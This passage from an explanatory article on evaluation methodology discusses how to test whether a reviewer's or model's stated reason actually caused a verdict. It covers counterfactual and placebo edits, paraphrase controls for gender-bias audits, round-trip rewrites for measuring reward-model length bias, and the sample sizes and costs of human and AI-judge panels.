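Each comparison counts only the items where the two versions led to different results. In Part A, the model chose the named rival in 25 items only when the rival's profile contained the missing fact, and in 7 items only when it contained the irrelevant sentence. Dividing 25 by 7 gives an odds ratio of 3.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.54 to 8.26. The table gives these counts for every comparison, with p-values in brackets.

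| What differs | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, at the named rival | 25 to 7 (0.021) | 10 to 6 (1.00) | 32 to 15 (0.149) |
| Content, at the unmentioned option | 17 to 6 (0.243) | 13 to 4 (0.245) | 22 to 5 (0.017) |
| Location, with the named fact | 34 to 18 (0.243) | 15 to 18 (1.00) | 51 to 25 (0.035) |
| Location, with the irrelevant sentence | 19 to 9 (0.349) | 11 to 9 (1.00) | 36 to 9 (0.0008) |

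The p-values include a Holm correction for running twelve tests. Without it, if no edit had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one p-value fell below 0.05. The correction raises the p-values to keep that chance at or below 5%. Four of the corrected p-values are below 0.05.

The effect of adding the named fact to the named rival in Part A is the best evidence that the stated reasons mattered. It remains significant before correction when any one of the three models is left out. But the net gain was only 18 of about 380 usable items, just under 5%, and the two sentences led to the same result in more than nine out of ten items.

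That doesn't make the other reasons rationalizations. Rastogi never repaired the profile of the correct answer, so the models usually had another reason not to choose the repaired option. *The Hole in the Wall* isn't one of the two films in the question, and choosing it was a mistake. A candidate can also lose without any fault because another is better. The test is easier to interpret when the reviewer accepts or rejects one answer at a time.

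Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect the effect of content at the unmentioned option. In Part A, the p-value for that comparison was 0.035 before correction and 0.243 after. A researcher who had committed to this one test in advance could argue that it needs no correction, but the result also disappears if either Llama or Mistral is excluded. In Part C, the same comparison remains significant after correction but depends on Mistral alone.

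Part B did not clearly replicate either content effect, but it doesn't refute them, because Part B was smaller and the difference between its results and Part A's could be chance. All six content comparisons in the table point in the same direction, as we would expect from a small real effect. Part B's models all belong to the Qwen family or build on it, so they are a narrow test of whether the effect generalizes.

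Larger models may behave differently. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text to change their own prediction. With each doubling in model size, the edits' success rate rose by 12 percentage points. This suggests that larger models are better at identifying what their decisions depend on, though writing an edit is a different task from naming a missing fact.

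The named fact and the irrelevant sentence also differed in more than relevance:

- **Other candidates:** Because the fact came from another candidate's profile, 28.0% of these sentences mentioned another candidate, compared with 4.3% of the irrelevant ones. This seems to have worked against the effect. When Rastogi kept only items in which neither sentence did so, the odds ratio in Part A rose from 3.14 to 4.75. (The comparison leaves out items whose sentences he could not reconstruct, so it starts below 3.57.)
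- **Fluency:** In the third of items where the two sentences were closest in fluency, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant (p = 0.099).
- **Dates:** A new date can change which candidate is the right answer. But in Part A the effect was larger outside the questions where a date might matter, with an odds ratio of 5.33 compared with 2.25.

Fluency is the most troubling of these. Saying that a film "was the 39th season" of a football league is nonsense, and nonsense might make a model less likely to choose an option when a sensible but irrelevant sentence would have had no effect. Rastogi therefore treats the results as bounds on an effect rather than as establishing one.

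### The same sentence in a different place

The smallest p-value in the table comes from Part C's test of an irrelevant sentence, one that did not supply what the model had asked for. This sentence led models to choose the edited option in 36 items only when it was in the named rival's profile, and in 9 items only when it was in the unmentioned option's profile. The wording was the same in both profiles apart from the candidate's name.

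The named rival may simply have been the runner-up already. Before any edit, the models in Part C gave it about 2.4 times the probability of the unmentioned option, so a smaller increase could make it the top choice. Rastogi checked this with items where the two options started with similar probabilities. The irrelevant sentence still had more effect when placed at the rival, by 8 items to 1, but nearly all of these items came from Llama, and nine differing results are too few to settle the question.

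Rastogi also forced the model to answer with a single letter and recorded the probability of each letter. These probabilities agreed with the model's written choices on the direction of every content effect but disagreed on four of the six location effects, including this one. He tested three explanations for the disagreement, and none held up. The finding that location matters is therefore strong for written choices but doubtful for the models' underlying probabilities.

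In a test with people, the placebo edit to the ibuprofen answer should go in the two condescending lines themselves. An edit to the fourth paragraph might change nothing because few readers care about that paragraph, while almost any change to the first line might affect a reviewer who was close to accepting the answer.

### When the experimenter misreads the verdict

Rastogi's program extracted the models' choices with fixed text-matching rules, and one of the rules was wrong. When the irrelevant sentence was in the 1921 film's profile, Llama chose *Nootrukku Nooru* at the start of its reply and then gave its reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall*, but the program recorded *The Hole in the Wall* as the choice. It made this kind of mistake in 17.1% of the replies that Rastogi could check.

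With the faulty rule, six instead of four of the twelve comparisons would have survived the correction for multiple tests. Nothing in the resulting figures would have looked odd. Rastogi found the problem by comparing the program's readings with those of an independent rule, and the corrected version agreed with that rule on all 10,038 replies.

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a similar rule, used on mathematics answers, that ignored how decimals and thousands are written in French and German. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that text-matching rules failed to find an answer in 0.1% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's replies on one multiple-choice test and in 25.2% on another. A misread answer is harder to notice than a missing one because it looks like ordinary data instead of leaving a blank.

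Rastogi's rules misclassified reasons as well as choices. One rule searched for "son" to find complaints about parentage, but "son" also occurs in "person" and "Johnson", and the rule mislabelled 112 of 127 items. In 15.7% of items, the model had only ranked the rival below its choice, without identifying anything as missing. Without those items, the effect of the named fact's location in Part C is no longer significant after the correction.

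Human comments can be misread in the same way. "I'd have rejected this for its tone, but the advice is right" is an acceptance that a hurried reader or a program could record as a rejection. Reviewers should give the verdict with a button and write their reason in a separate box. Someone should also check a sample of the comments against the recorded verdicts before any results are calculated.

### The second verdict and the first

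Even if the sentences and the rules had no problems, a switch would show only what the model does with the new profile. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision. The new sentence could have drawn attention to the profile, or made the model unsure by contradicting the rest of it. For example, the 1921 film's profile names Maxwell Karger as its director, but the added sentence implies that Rollin directed it.

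Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object more broadly that editing a model's input and looking at its output shows only whether the model's outputs are consistent with one another. A model's choices and explanations could come from separate internal processes that happen to agree, in which case the explanation would not describe how the model made the choice. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing an input changes the output, the output depends on that input in that context, which is a fact about how the model reasons.

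The reply is somewhat persuasive here because the models always repeated their choices when nothing had changed. In the film example, the added sentence alone changed Llama's choice, so Llama would have chosen *The Hole in the Wall* if its profile had contained that sentence from the start. The same test would be less conclusive for a human reviewer, who might have changed their mind anyway.

But it doesn't follow that the model rejected the film because the profile didn't mention a death. Adding the sentence "This is the correct answer" might also have changed the choice, yet nobody would say that the model had rejected the film for lacking that sentence. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) distinguishes predicting what an intervention will do from deciding whether an earlier event caused an outcome that has already happened. Rastogi's edit addresses the first problem, but a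 developer with a rejected answer is asking what caused that rejection.

Complaints about omissions are especially hard to test this way, because supplying the missing fact always adds something that may be attractive in itself. A different useful fact, one that nobody had said was missing, is a better control for this than an irrelevant sentence. If a reviewer rejects an answer about ibuprofen for leaving out the maximum dose, one version could add the dose and another an equally long warning that alcohol raises the risk of stomach bleeding. If he would accept either version, he didn't need the dose specifically and may just have wanted more detail. If he would accept only the version with the dose, his stated reason has much better support. Both additions should be true, so that he doesn't react to an error the editor introduced.

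The reviewer should not judge both versions himself, because he would remember the first and may stick to his original verdict. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Conitzer, 2023) describes a trial designed to detect whether 108 researchers would stick to their earlier verdicts in this way. One group reviewed a flawed paper and later saw a corrected version, while the other group saw only the corrected version. The flaw lowered the first group's initial scores. If that group's scores for the corrected paper stayed below the other group's, the earlier verdict would be a likely explanation, because both groups would have read the same corrected text. Developers can make the same comparison by adding the missing dose to several rejected answers and showing them to the original reviewers and to a fresh panel.

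## Edits that change more than the named feature: patient gender and reward-model rewrites

Rastogi compared the missing fact with an irrelevant sentence because any new sentence might have changed a model's choice. Rewording a text can also change a verdict, even when the meaning stays the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used 919 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset, to measure how often this happens. Each describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis. The researchers left out questions where the patient's gender was medically relevant.

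An 8-billion-parameter version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions when words such as "he" and "she" were swapped. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1% of the answers. The difference is about seven questions and could well be chance (p = 0.27), but an auditor who tested only the gender swap could easily report the 14.9% as gender bias.

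A 70-billion-parameter version changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. The 1.4-point difference between the two edits was statistically significant (p = 0.04), so gender probably had a small effect on the larger model, though far smaller than the 7.4% figure alone would suggest.

The smaller model may also have responded to gender on some questions, because the two edits may have changed different answers. But 14.9% is poor evidence of gender bias when harmless rewording produces nearly the same figure.

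### Why every edit is a compound treatment

Changing a patient's gender in a text means changing some of its words. An editor might swap the pronouns or write "gender: female", and a model might respond differently to the two versions even though they describe the same patient. Causal inference researchers call such an edit a compound treatment because it combines the intended change with a particular wording. "The effect of the patient's gender" therefore has no single value until someone specifies the wording.

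The removal edit for the ibuprofen answer is also a compound treatment. It replaced "As you would know if you had read the packet" with "The packet advises against taking it for this long". The new opening is polite, but it also tells the woman immediately that three weeks is too long, while the original left its advice to the last paragraph. If the reviewer accepts the polite version, the earlier advice may be the reason. An editor who notices this off-target change can write "The packet covers long-term use" instead, but other off-target changes may go unnoticed.

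Yang and colleagues describe three ways to deal with compound treatments. Researchers can define an edit so precisely that the remaining choices of wording don't matter, word it in several ways and check that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect across wordings. Yang and colleagues use a version of the last approach and test whether an edit has a larger effect than a harmless paraphrase of the same size.

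### Matching the paraphrase to the edit

Bigger paraphrases change more answers. Yang and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whether patients could manage their symptoms at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads) changed 6% of its answers, and those that changed 60% of the tokens changed 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavy paraphrase would therefore make the swap look harmless, and comparing a heavy rewrite with a one-word paraphrase would make the rewrite look powerful.

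To match them, the researchers first measured each edit:

share of tokens changed = (tokens inserted, deleted or replaced) ÷ (tokens in the original)

They then asked another model, GPT-5.2, for a paraphrase that changed the same share of tokens as the gender swap. They told it how close it had come and let it try up to 50 times to get within half a percentage point. In one example, a patient describes "a somewhat intense ache" in her arms after sneezing. The gender swap changed one of the 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

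Each question then provides its own comparison:

difference = (change in the model's answer after the gender swap) − (change after the paraphrase)

A paired t-test checks whether the average difference is further above zero than chance would explain. Pairing helps because some questions are close calls, where almost any edit has a large effect. Subtracting one change from the other within the same question removes much of that variation.

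### Effects that don't change the answer

A flip rate is the share of answers that change, so it counts a shift in probability only when a different answer becomes the most likely one. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still "yes" and the flip rate doesn't change. Yang and colleagues therefore also used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the two probability distributions directly. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For the fall from 95% to 85%, it is about 0.02.

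Yang and colleagues applied both kinds of measure to MedPerturb, a collection of 100 patient descriptions from an earlier study. That study had reported that edits to gender and style influenced language models' decisions more than human experts' decisions. Yang and colleagues tested two Llama models with four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertainty such as "maybe", and adding expressive language such as exclamations. Combining the two models and four edits with three yes-or-no questions about treatment and five measures of change gave 120 tests.

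Only 5 of the 120 tests remained significant after the paraphrase comparison and a correction for multiple tests. All five concerned expressive language and the smaller model, and none concerned gender. If no edit had any effect beyond paraphrasing, the corrected threshold would produce an average of about half a false positive across the 120 tests, so chance is unlikely to explain all five. But the five results are different measures of the same model's answers to two questions, so they don't count as five separate findings.

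The other 115 results are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because 72 of the 120 tests used the flip rate or one of two similar measures, which rarely detected even moderate effects in simulations. The method can detect a large effect. When the researchers asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's. But with only 100 descriptions, the tests could have missed subtle effects of gender on treatment.

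A larger dataset did show a gender effect beyond that of paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But the swaps had a consistent direction, with a change from man to woman lowering the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 38%. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so few biographies were near 50% and the shift rarely changed the answer.

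Tests that measure the size of a change but not its direction can miss this kind of effect. Yang and colleagues also re-examined DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people of different races, genders and ages. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, but this and the other 13 demographic comparisons failed the paraphrase test, which checked only whether the demographic edit moved the answers further than a paraphrase did. If every demographic edit raised the log-odds by one, while half the paraphrases raised them by one and half lowered them by one, the test would find no difference, even though only the demographic edits consistently favoured one group.

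Developers testing a reviewer's reason expect the removal edit to produce more acceptances, so they should count flips towards acceptance and flips towards rejection separately.

### Why repeating the question is not enough

To test the MedPerturb edits, Yang and colleagues also asked models the same question repeatedly with some randomness in their answers, which is the equivalent of showing a reviewer the unedited answer twice. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did, but in 12 of those 14 it did not change them significantly more than a paraphrase did.

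The researchers acknowledge that some of that drop may come from differences between the two statistical tests. Still, repeating the same wording can't show how someone responds to new wording. A removal edit therefore needs a placebo edit for comparison, even if the reviewer gives the same verdict every time he reads the original.

### Comparing a rewrite with its round trip

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) study reward models, which score AI answers and are trained to predict human preferences. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, so they want to know whether a reward model is scoring helpfulness or something else, such as length.

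One can test whether a reward model favours longer answers by lengthening an answer and comparing the scores, but the rewrite may change other features too. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to lengthen answers and change nothing else. It also cleaned up the formatting and made the tone slightly more formal. If the reward model favours tidy text, the longer version may score higher because it is tidier.

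Their solution is to have GPT-4o shorten the longer version again. This produces a round-trip rewrite, which is short like the original but tidy like the longer version. Two estimates of the effect of length are then possible:

- single-rewrite estimate = score of the long rewrite − score of the short original
- RATE estimate = score of the long rewrite − score of the short round trip

One of their examples is a roughly formatted list that begins "Pros for ssd's: -Smaller form factors available". It received these scores:

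| Version | Length | Formatting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Short | Rough | 0.1339 |
| Rewrite | Long | Tidy | 0.1735 |
| Round trip | Short | Tidy | 0.1633 |

The single-rewrite estimate is 0.1735 − 0.1339 = 0.0396, and the RATE estimate is 0.1735 − 0.1633 = 0.0102. The round trip scores 0.0294 higher than the original, although both are short. If rewriting had the same side effects both times, they caused about three-quarters of the apparent effect of length.

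One example can be misleading, because GPT-4o won't make exactly the same incidental changes on each pass. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen examples for length. The single-rewrite estimate favours the longer version in all eight and averages 0.019, while the RATE estimate favours the shorter version in three and averages 0.002. Eight examples are too few to measure the effect of length, but they show how much the estimate can depend on the choice of comparison.

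### What has to be true for the side effects to cancel

The method assumes that the score is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the attribute and the content that rewriting leaves alone, and one that depends on details that rewriting may alter. It also assumes that the rewriter's incidental changes follow the same pattern in both directions. For example, if the rewrite and the round trip have equally tidy formatting on average, subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of tidiness. Subtracting the original's score would leave that effect in, because the original was never tidied.

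The second assumption fails if lengthening an answer adds facts that shortening it doesn't remove. It also fails if the rewriter restores a fault and makes it worse than it was in the original. In one of the paper's examples, which tested sentiment, the original answer called bouillabaisse a "great example of a seafood soup", but the dataset labelled it negative. The positive rewrite called the soup "wonderful", and the round trip, which rewrote that answer to be negative again, called it "a disappointing example". The original scored 0.1005, the positive rewrite 0.1023 and the round trip 0.0506. Comparing the positive rewrite with the original gives an effect of 0.0018, whereas the RATE estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is 0.0517 and mostly reflects a complaint that GPT-4o invented.

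Reber and colleagues recommend reading samples of the rewrites and revising the instructions. They found that GPT-4o sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it. In a neutral question about folding clothes, it also changed "always the same size" to "annoyingly the same size".

### Where the estimates disagree

Reber and colleagues also compared RATE with a naive estimate, which involves no rewriting. It subtracts the average score of the short texts in a dataset from the average score of the long ones. If the long texts also happen to be more positive or more helpful, the naive estimate counts the effects of those qualities as effects of length.

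They demonstrated this with a program that scores how positive a film review is. The score should not depend on the review's length. They selected reviews so that length and sentiment were increasingly correlated, until all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The naive estimate of the effect of length grew large, but the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

The naive and RATE estimates also disagreed about real reward models. The naive estimate exaggerated one model's preference for length. A later model, designed to correct that model's biases, did not share this preference, but the RATE estimates suggested that it penalized complex answers. Developers who fix one bias should check whether they have introduced another.

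The film-review experiment supports rewriting texts rather than comparing existing ones, but it gives weaker support for rewriting them twice. In a similar experiment on helpfulness, estimates from single and double rewrites both stayed nearly constant as the mix of texts changed, though the double-rewrite estimates were somewhat steadier. A constant estimate could still be wrong by the same amount every time.

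The choice mattered more for another dataset, a collection of answers to everyday questions, where the two methods gave very different estimates of the effect of length. This disagreement doesn't show which method is right, so the case for a second rewrite depends mainly on whether its assumptions are plausible for the texts at hand.

### Making a placebo edit that works

A placebo edit should be about as large as the removal edit, but larger edits are harder to match. In the MedPerturb experiment, Yang and colleagues tried to match 196 edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, and only 43 of the paraphrases came within half a point. The expressive version of the message about sneezing required 222 token changes to a text of 58 tokens. GPT-5.2's closest paraphrase made 142 changes, and the result was hardly a neutral rewording because it turned a short, casual message into a long, formal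 one.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) had a similar problem with CEBaB, whose human editors often rewrote much of a short review. The paper tested probes, which estimate a concept from a language model's internal activity. A probe's service score should not change when an editor changes only what a review says about the food. On a scale where 1 is the gap between good and bad service, food edits shifted one model's service scores by a median of 0.25, even when the probes' training data had not linked food to service. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, shifted them by 0.06. But the placebo edits were smaller than the human ones, which may partly explain the smaller shift.

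Synonyms can also make a text worse. Klein had two language models check 158 placebo edits to the restaurant reviews. One accepted 92% of them and the other only 46%, mostly because it rated the new wording as less fluent or as changing the opinion. The stricter model may have been too strict, but if it was right, about half of these placebo edits were not neutral.

Even an edit that passes the checks can change something it wasn't meant to. Klein had two further models read accepted edits to Amazon reviews. Each edit was supposed to add or remove a negation without changing the opinion. One model judged that 12% of the edits had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text, and the other judged that 22% had. One edit had turned "one-of-a-kind" into "not ordinary", which is fainter praise.

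For the ibuprofen answer, the placebo edit belongs in the two condescending lines, because location matters too, and it has to keep them equally condescending. These versions are about the right size:

| | Opening | Close | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | As you would know if you had read the packet | Hopefully that is simple enough to follow | |
| Removal edit | The packet advises against taking it for this long | Hopefully that answers your question | 15 |
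| Placebo edit | Reading the packet would have told you this already | Hopefully that was not too hard to understand | 14 |

Readers who don't know the purpose of the edits should rate how condescending the original and the placebo are. If the placebo is less condescending, the reviewer may accept it more often for that reason, which would make the removal edit look less effective than it is. A more condescending placebo could have the opposite effect.

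### From models to human readers

Yang and colleagues and Reber and colleagues both tested models, so the 14.1% figure is weak evidence of how often a paraphrase would change a person's verdict. People might not notice that "somewhat" has become "fairly", but an experiment with economists shows that they respond to wording.

For *Writing Matters* (2024), Feld, Lines and Ross asked 30 economists to judge papers by PhD students. Each economist read five papers in their original form and five different papers that editors had improved. The economists rated the edited papers 0.4 points higher on an 11-point scale and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference, according to Conversable Economist's *better writing is perceived as better thinking* (2024).

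One editor improved the structure of each paper and a second polished the sentences, according to BYU's summary of the study. The figures therefore show what can happen when an edit also improves the writing. Someone who removes condescension from an AI answer may also fix a clumsy sentence, and that fix may account for some of the new acceptances. The effects were particularly large for papers that were badly written to begin with, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Writing Matters* (2022), so the same editing may improve a fluent chatbot answer less.

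A placebo edit can measure the effect of rewording the two lines, but not every side effect of removing the condescension. Suppose nobody noticed that the polite version moves the advice from the end to the opening. The placebo leaves the advice at the end, so it can't reveal this problem, but a round-trip rewrite can. A second editor puts the condescension back into the polite version and changes nothing else. The opening becomes "As you would know if you had read it, the packet advises against taking it for this long", and the original closing line returns.

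Four groups of 100 fresh readers might then respond like this, with invented numbers:

| Version | Condescending | Early advice | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No | 20 |
| Placebo edit | Yes | No | 23 |
| Removal edit | No | Yes | 55 |
| Round trip | Yes | Yes | 40 |

The removal edit gains 35 acceptances over the original, 32 over the placebo, and only 15 over the round trip. The round trip itself gains 20 over the original. Both are condescending, so something else in the edit produced those 20 acceptances, probably the early advice. The developers could learn that something besides condescension mattered without suspecting the advice beforehand.

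The round trip has to restore the condescension to its original strength, so the readers who rate the placebo should rate the round trip too. The method also assumes that effects add up, which yes-or-no verdicts can easily violate. Consider a reader who rejects an answer only if it is both condescending and slow to give its advice. She rejects the original but accepts both the removal edit and the round trip, since neither has both faults. Comparing those two versions would suggest that condescension made no difference to her, even though making the original polite while leaving its advice late would have changed her verdict.

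If the round trip produces many more acceptances than the original, the developers should look for the side effect and write a cleaner removal edit. Here, opening with "The packet covers long-term use" would remove the condescension and leave the advice at the end, and this reader would accept it.

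## A full test of one rejected answer, with its numbers and costs

The polite version of the ibuprofen answer is clean enough for a full test when it opens with "The packet covers long-term use". All the verdicts in this example are invented, but the prices are real.

The developers recruit 600 people who have never seen the answer and ask each to accept or reject one of six versions. Three versions come from the rejected answer, and three come from the short accepted reply that opens with "Stop taking it and see your doctor". The removal edit keeps its existing placebo, but the addition edit needs a different one because the short reply has no condescension to keep. That placebo adds two polite lines of similar length, such as "You can also check this in the packet".

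| Version | Condescending | Rejected by (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected answer, original | Yes | 70 |
| Rejected answer, placebo edit | Yes | 62 |
| Rejected answer, removal edit | No | 40 |
| Accepted reply, original | No | 16 |
| Accepted reply, placebo addition | No | 18 |
| Accepted reply, addition edit | Yes | 33 |

The removal edit gets 30 fewer rejections than the original. But the placebo edit also gets 8 fewer, so the best estimate of what the condescension itself did is 62 − 40 = 22 percentage points. With 100 people per version, the 95% confidence interval is:

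22 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 100) = 22 ± 14, or about 8 to 36 points

So the condescension probably mattered to this panel, though we can't tell from the test whether it mattered a little or a lot. In the reverse test, the condescending lines raise the rejection rate by 15 points, with an interval of about 3 to 27.

We can also use these figures to roughly answer the questions about necessity and sufficiency. Of the 62 rejections of the placebo version, at least 22 (35%) depended on the condescension. The share would be higher if some readers preferred the condescending version, because their verdicts would offset some of the effect. Of the 82 people who accepted the reply with the placebo addition, at least 15 (18%) would have rejected it if it had contained a sneer. Another 40 people rejected even the polite version, so they see at least one other fault in the answer.

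### How many reviewers the test needs

A standard formula gives the number of reviewers per version, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates:

reviewers per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For 62% against 40%, the formula gives about 77 people per version. For a 10-point effect, 62% against 52%, it gives about 380, because halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. A panel of 100 per version would detect that smaller effect only about 30% of the time, so a null result from such a panel would be only weak evidence against it.

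The reverse test is a little too small. It needs about 129 people per version to distinguish 33% from 18% with 80% power, and 100 people per version give about 70% power.

All these numbers are far above normal practice in annotation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 40,000 human comparisons of AI answers, had three to five people judge each item. Suppose the developers used five people per version and took the majority verdict. If the true rejection rates were 62% and 40%, the majority verdict would change from reject to accept only 49% of the time. If the edit had no effect and both rates were 62%, the verdict would still change from reject to accept 20% of the time.

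### What thirty hours cost

At three minutes each, 600 reviewers spend 30 hours in total testing one reason for rejecting one output. Three minutes seems about right because physician trainees in *MedPAIR* (2025) averaged 3.28 minutes per medical question, although they also had to pick an answer and label which sentences were relevant.

Prolific recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour and adds a fee of 42.857% for companies or about 33.3% for universities and non-profits, according to its page *What is your pricing?*. At $12 an hour, thirty hours cost a company $514 and a university $480, before any tax on the fee. Prolific also cites research suggesting that studies of up to 15 minutes should pay about $12.50 an hour, since lower pay attracts a narrower range of people.

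Researchers often pay more. Annotators earned $14 an hour for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) and about $18 for *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026). At those rates, a company's bill would be $600 or $771. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) values clinicians' time at $100 an hour, so 30 hours would cost $3,000. The ibuprofen test doesn't need clinicians, because the complaint is about how the answer treats an ordinary person, but one clinician should still check that the edits didn't change the medical content.

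Unusable verdicts raise the price. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgments for failed attention checks and similar problems. At that rate, the developers would have to recruit about 710 people to keep 600, and the $514 would become about $609. The increase can be much larger. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers had to decide whether "they" meant one person or several, at a nominal price of $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay everyone but used only some of the workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Carefully recruited local students had a higher nominal price, $68.75, but cost less per usable example.

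Developers with little money can run only the most important comparison. Testing the placebo and removal edits, with 77 reviewers for each, takes 7.7 hours in total and costs a company about $132. This leaves out the reverse test and any measure of how many people reject the original. If only 10% of a fresh panel rejected the original, no edit could lower that rate much, so it is worth showing it to a few dozen people before paying an editor.

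### When an AI judge can go first

A team with 40 stated reasons to test would pay about $20,600 for 40 full panels. AI judges are much cheaper, so the team might use them to choose which reasons to send to people. For *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-4o made 4,740 judgments of medical answers for $30.98. At that rate, 600 judgments would cost about $4. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a comparison of labels for hate speech on TikTok, each label cost 8.3 cents from a human and 0.1 cents from GPT-5.2.

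A screening judge can disagree with people about some answers, but it has to respond to the same edits, and there is some reason to doubt that it will. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote descriptions of patients and asked physicians and language models what care each patient needed. When the rewrite made the patient's language more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points. The researchers then looked only at cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. On these cases, GPT-4o lost an average of 3.6 points across four kinds of edit, and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0. Selecting cases this way biases the comparison in the physicians' favour, but the models still changed their recommendations where most physicians did not. A judge like that would pass too many reasons about tone on to the human panel, which would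 catch the mistake, but the extra reviews would waste money.

Missing a real cause is more serious, because nobody tests a reason once the screen has rejected it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge picked the answer that users clearly preferred only 59.6% of the time, about as often as always guessing the more common choice would. A judge can also be so lenient that its verdicts barely change. The AI judges in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* marked 40% to 60% of facts about a user as relevant to a request, while people marked about 20%. If a judge accepts nearly every version of the ibuprofen answer, removing the condescension can't lower the rejection rate much.

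Showing a model examples can help when it grades too leniently or too harshly. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, people gave 88% of a set of summaries the top mark for fluency, while Gemini-Flash gave it to 1%. After seeing four examples, Gemini-Flash gave it to 68%. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) warns that results from an inconsistent model can depend on the wording of the question, and recommends checking a model's preferences against human ones.

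So a screen needs its own test. The developers could have the judge rank all 40 reasons for about $160, then run human panels on the ten edits that moved the judge most and on five chosen at random from the other thirty. The 15 panels would cost about $7,700. If any of the random five changes people's verdicts, the screen is discarding real causes. This check is still weak. If six of the thirty discarded reasons were real causes, a random five would miss all six about 30% of the time.

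Asking one model the same question 100 times gives a precise estimate of what that model does. It doesn't show whether other reviewers would do the same, so the 100 answers can't be treated as a panel of 100.

### The original reviewer or a fresh panel

The 600 strangers can't show why the original reviewer rejected the answer. He may or may not be among the roughly 35% whose rejection depended on the condescension. Asking him again tests his own judgment and also removes a source of noise. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that comparing an annotator with himself eliminates the differences between annotators. Those differences are a large part of why a fresh panel needs 77 people per version.

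But he remembers calling the answer condescending and may want his second verdict to fit. People's preferences are also less stable than the comparison assumes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), so about a third of their preferences did not recur even though nobody had edited the answers. The figure was 74% for answers they had first called "much" better and 59% for those they had called "slightly" better. Some of the other 24 preferences may have become ties rather than reversals, and ten people are a small sample.

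Annotators looked more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where every repeated rating fell within one point of the first on a five-point scale. But they were rating how similar two texts were, which probably depends less on taste than deciding whether an answer is acceptable. Even a one-point change can flip the decision if it crosses the line between accepting and rejecting.

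The reason may be less stable than the verdict. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled what each segment did in the story. The expert did this three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months, and cut the texts in much the same places each time but often gave the segments different labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the boundaries scored 0.47 to 0.73 and the labels 0.17 to 0.29. This is only one reader doing an unusual task, but if reviewers behave similarly, the man might object to the opening line every time he reads it and call it condescending in March and dismissive in June. That is another reason to have him mark passages.

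Developers will rarely find a published figure for how often people change their minds on a task like theirs. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argued that researchers should measure whether annotators agree with their own earlier labels, and found that researchers seldom did. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a later count of 56 papers that reported this self-agreement, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. Measuring self-agreement also has side effects. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that people who repeat a task may get careless or relax their standards when tired.

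If the developers are deciding whether to add a criterion to the objective, the panel's verdicts matter more than this reviewer's, because the change will affect every user. They can show each panel member only one version of the answer, as Gourabathina and colleagues did with physicians and cases. If the developers want to know whether this reviewer's explanations are worth acting on, they have to test him again. They should wait some weeks and mix the edited answer with others he hasn't seen.

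### How little one flip proves

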